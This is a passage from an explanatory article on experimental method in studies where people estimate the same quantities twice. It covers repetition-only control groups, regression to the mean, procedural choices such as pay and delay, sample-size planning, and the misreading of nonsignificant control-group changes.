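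*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies that used this design to measure behaviour rather than estimates. One illustrates how much a first round could matter. Some Norwegian students were trained to teach others about sex and some were not, and part of each group first filled in a long questionnaire. Six months later, among students who had filled it in, 70% of the trained and 51% of the untrained reported using a condom the last time they had sex. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 43% and 52%. The training seemed to help only students who had answered the questionnaire first, though the pattern was weaker after a year. Across the ten studies, the review found little evidence of such interactions between measurement and intervention, but there were too few good studies to rule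 them out.

Interactions are hard to measure. In another of the ten studies, health education raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 percentage points among women interviewed beforehand and by 13 among those who weren't. Even with 815 women, a rough 95% interval for the difference between those effects runs from −5 to 20 points. In the invented example, the interaction is 2 points and the effect of information on people answering again is 10. With four separate, equally variable groups, researchers would need about 50 times as many people to measure the interaction as reliably as that effect.

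### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting the control group's improvement works only if information is the only difference between the two groups. Random assignment removes differences between the people in each group, apart from those due to chance. Both groups should also answer the same questions the same number of times, with the same time to think. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) kept the control group's screen up for 3.5 seconds after each rating, the time the other group needed to see its feedback.

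Matching the number of answers can be hard when researchers compare two kinds of information. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues compared chatrooms with exchanges of numbers. Everyone spent four and a half minutes on each question, but people in the chatrooms answered twice, while people exchanging numbers answered five times. A repetition-only control would need two versions, one with two answers and one with five.

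The control group must also stay free of the information. This is hard to guarantee when the same people take part in every condition, as in the Zürich study, because what they learn on one question may affect their answer to the next. But this design lets researchers compare people with themselves, which removes a lot of variation.

Even if the groups are perfectly comparable, the 10 points measure the effect of adding information to a second attempt, not how people arrived at their second answers. Someone who sees the group's average may adopt it without thinking about the question again. In that case, the information has replaced the rethinking that the control group did.

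### Regression to the mean

People who give an unusually high answer tend to give a lower one the next time. Their first answer was usually high partly because of noise, which is unlikely to be as large in the same direction again. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two answers. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* predicts one measurement from another by multiplying the distance from the average by the correlation and by the ratio of the two standard deviations. If answers are equally spread in both rounds, the ratio is 1, so with a correlation of 0.6, people whose first answer was 50 above the average are expected to answer 30 above it the second time.

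Suppose the truth and the average answer are both 200, and the standard deviation is 25 in both rounds. People who first missed by 50 have a squared error of 2,500. Their second answers scatter around 230 or 170, and their mean squared error falls to 1,300. Anyone who studied only these people would see their error nearly halve. But the mean squared error of people whose first answer was exactly right rises from 0 to 400, and that of the whole group stays at 625.

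People's second answers move toward the average answer, which may not be the truth. If the truth were 230, people who first said 230 would move down to about 218 on average, and those who first said 250 would average 230, the correct answer.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they recruit people because of an extreme reading. *The mean side of the force* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95, whose average reading will probably fall without any treatment. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the patients first and then randomly deciding who gets the treatment, so that both groups regress equally. Researchers who want to help the worst estimators can likewise pick people with poor first answers and randomly assign them to see information or just answer again. Barnett, van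 der Pols and Dobson (2005) add in *Regression to the mean* that the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error, so it should be large for noisy guesses.

Subtracting the improvement of a control group chosen this way is still valid, but that improvement no longer measures what answering again does to people. In trials of brief advice about alcohol, control groups often report drinking less at the end, which suggests that being asked about their drinking may have changed it. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, suspected that regression explained part of the change. They followed 967 people for six months and found that those who started with higher scores on a drinking questionnaire tended to have larger falls.

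Correlating people's first answers with the change that follows is not a sound way to test whether those who start furthest off learn the most. As Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) explain in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the first answer appears in both quantities, since the change is the second answer minus the first. Even if the two answers were unrelated, the correlation between the first answer and the change would be −0.71. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about −0.45, again without any learning.

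Chiolero and colleagues recommend a correction that adds k, the share of the variance that is noise, to the slope of the change on the first answer, then divides the sum by 1 − k. In the example, the change falls by 0.4 points for each extra point in the first answer, so the slope is −0.4. If 40% of the variance is noise, the corrected slope is zero, and people who started high had no tendency to come down beyond what the noise produced.

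Estimating k is difficult. Medical researchers can repeat a measurement after a few minutes, but people who answer a question again that soon may remember their first answer, which would make the noise look smaller than it is. If the researchers set k at 20% in this example, the corrected slope would be −0.25, and they would report learning that never happened. A control group is safer. If control participants who start 50 too high end up 30 too high on average, and informed participants who start equally high end up 22 too high, the information accounts for 8 points of the movement.

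*The need to control for regression to the mean* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows that regression can be mistaken for social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, they learned that a group's rating was on the screen, hidden in a black box. Half an hour later they rated the faces again. The usual analysis found that their ratings had moved toward the group's (p < 0.001), although they had never seen the group's ratings.

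The computer generated each group rating by raising or lowering the student's own rating. A student who gave a face an 8 could only see a lower group rating, and an 8 tends to fall on a second rating even without one. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the apparent influence of the group rating disappeared.

Schnuerch and colleagues randomly assigned 54 students to see the group's ratings or not. Both groups seemed to follow the ratings, but the students who could see them did so significantly more, so earlier studies of this kind may have detected some real social influence. Schnuerch and colleagues then used the students who couldn't see the ratings as a control group to predict, from each rating's starting level alone, how much it would change. They subtracted this prediction from the changes made by the students who could see the ratings. This method keeps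 extreme first ratings in the analysis, which matters because social influence might be strongest for them.

### Choices that change the repetition effect

Two studies can both include a repetition-only control and measure different things, because small details of the procedure affect how people answer again.

| Choice | What it can do | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the earlier answer | Makes it easy to repeat, but also to spot a slip | Treat all groups alike |
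| Asking for a "different" answer | Makes people abandon answers they would have kept | Allow repeats and count them |
| Announcing the second round | People may put off thinking or note down their answers | Keep it a surprise, or report what people knew |
| Delay | Weakens memory of the first answer, but leaves time for news and conversation | Use the same delay for all groups |
| Pay | Changes how much care people take in each round | Pay for one answer chosen at random |
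| Correcting typing errors | Looks like a large gain in accuracy | Ask people to confirm unusual entries |
| Dropouts | Change who is in the later rounds | Compare the same people, and report losses by group |
| Looking up answers | Adds information that the researchers didn't provide | Limit time, supervise, and ask afterwards |

Researchers can tell participants more or less about the repetition in advance. Steegen and colleagues told their three-week group that there would be another session, but not that it would contain the same questions. They also asked these students not to discuss the task between sessions.

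Pay alone can make repetition appear to improve accuracy. Gürçay and colleagues rewarded accuracy only in the second answers. If people saved their effort for the paid answer, their first answers would have been worse than they could manage, making a second attempt look more useful than it is. But people working alone didn't improve consistently in that experiment, so any such effect was probably small.

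A single typing error can dominate a result. Suppose 100 people estimate a distance of 2,500 km and each misses by 1,000 km, but one of them types 15,000 instead of 1,500. The group's mean squared error is then about 2.55 million instead of 1 million. If that person types the number correctly in the second round, the mean squared error falls by 61%, though nobody has changed their mind. Steegen and colleagues limited this problem by preventing participants from entering percentages below 0 or above 100. Open-ended questions have no such limits, so researchers should decide before seeing the data which answers to exclude, and remove both of a person's answers if they exclude either one.

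Dropouts bias the subtraction if different kinds of people leave each group, for example if a tedious discussion drives away those who care least. Comparing only people who answered in both rounds doesn't fully solve this, because the people left in the two groups may no longer be alike. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, about 6% of answers were missing, and including people with incomplete answers gave similar results. Losses can be much larger over three weeks. Steegen and colleagues ended up with 140 of the 231 students who started.

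Twenty-one of those losses were students who had left the browser window during the study, possibly to look for answers. Asking people directly identified only one more. Steegen and colleagues also checked for an unusual number of second answers with almost no error, which would suggest that people had found the correct figures, and saw no such peak. That check would miss anyone who looked up only related information.

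### Comparing the last round with the average

Researchers usually compare the last answers of the informed group with those of the control group. But if each person answered twice, researchers can also average the two answers, and the average may be more accurate than the last answer.

In the invented example, suppose the mean squared gap between a control participant's two answers is 40. The average of the two answers then has an error of 97.5 − 10 = 87.5. That is 2.5 points above the error of the informed group's second answers, which is 85, even though the control participants never saw the information. If showing people the information is expensive, asking twice and averaging may be the better choice.

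If the informed group's two answers have a mean squared gap of 60, their average has an error of 92.5 − 15 = 77.5. The information therefore reduces the error by 10 points whether we compare last answers or averages, though the two comparisons can differ in other cases. Comparing one group's average with the other group's last answer would mix the benefit of information with the benefit of averaging.

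The same comparison is worth making for a crowd that answers over several rounds. If the last round's mean is no better than the mean of all rounds, the earlier answers still contain something useful. If it is clearly better, people may have learned something or blended their earlier answers with new ones. The control group helps distinguish these explanations, because its members can blend their answers but can't learn from the information.

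### How many people a study needs

A change is easier to detect when it is large and similar for everyone. The *standardised effect* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, so it reflects both. Steegen and colleagues combined three earlier studies and got a standardised effect of 0.17 for the gain in accuracy from averaging a person's two answers instead of using only the first. They calculated that they needed 439 people for 95% power, meaning that if the true effect were this large, 95 out of 100 such studies would find a statistically significant gain.

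The sample size needed for 95% power is roughly 13 divided by the square of the standardised effect. For an effect of 0.17 this gives 450 people, slightly more than 439 because 0.17 is rounded. Vul and Pashler's immediate group alone had an effect of 0.28, for which the same formula gives only about 166. Planning from a single published study is risky, since studies with larger effects are more likely to attract attention. The caution turned out to be unnecessary here, because the replication found an effect of 0.40. Its average gain was almost the same as Vul and Pashler's, but gains varied less from person to person.

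Detecting the repetition effect itself takes more people. In the replication's immediate group, the standardised difference between first and second answers was only 0.10. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 1,300 people, and with 471 the study had roughly a 60% chance of detecting it. Comparing the changes in two separate groups takes about twice as many people per group, or 2,600 per group for an effect of 0.10.

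How precisely a study can measure a change in crowd error depends on the number of crowds. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* had 320 control participants, but they formed eight crowds and so provide only eight measurements of the change. Judging by how much those eight measurements varied, a study would need about 40 control crowds, or 1,600 people, to measure the average change to within 0.02 times the standard deviation of the first answers. Crowd error fell by 0.08 on the same scale in the networks that exchanged estimates.

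### When the control group shows no significant change

Suppose the change in each group of the invented example has a standard error of 4 points. The control group's improvement of 5 points then has a 95% interval from about −3 to 13, where a negative number means that people got worse. Because this interval includes zero, the improvement isn't statistically significant. The informed group's improvement of 15 points is significant, since its interval runs from about 7 to 23.

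Researchers who conclude that repetition had no effect will credit all 15 points to the information. The direct comparison puts the information's effect at 10 points, with an interval from about −1 to 21, so these data can't rule out that the information did nothing. With four times as many people, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 improved equally on average. In 37% of the trials, the improvement was significant in one group but not in the other. With a different sample size or amount of improvement, this can happen half the time. In one of their real examples, an "anti-ageing" cream reduced wrinkles significantly (p = 0.013) and a plain cream did not (p = 0.11), but the difference between the creams was not significant.

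Gürçay and colleagues also tested each group separately, but they compared the groups directly too. In each of the two discussion conditions, second answers to 10 of the 16 questions were significantly more accurate than those of people working alone. Bland and Altman recommend adjusting such comparisons for the first measurement, which makes them more precise and accounts for chance differences at the start.

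Some studies still mistake a nonsignificant difference for no difference. *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* compared students who had taken a test before their course with students who hadn't. The differences were not significant, and the article concludes that the early test had no effect on the results. But a month after the course, students who hadn't taken the early test scored 1.4 points higher in the classroom version and 1.8 points higher in the online version, on scores of around 15.

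A useful report gives the estimated effect of repetition with its uncertainty interval, in the same units as the effect of information. Researchers can also decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter. If they choose 3 points, they can call repetition negligible when the interval runs from −1 to 2, but an interval from −3 to 13 is inconclusive.

A Bayes factor doesn't replace an interval for the size of the effect. When Steegen and colleagues tested whether a three-week delay increased the gain from averaging, the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about 13 to 1. However, the alternative hypothesis gave a 50% chance to standardised effects larger than 1, which is far beyond anything in this field. The interval for the standardised difference ran from −0.17 to 0.21, or roughly from 21 points less gain in squared error to 26 points more. The gain without a delay was 48 points,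 so the delay could have reduced the benefit of averaging by more than 40% or increased it by half.
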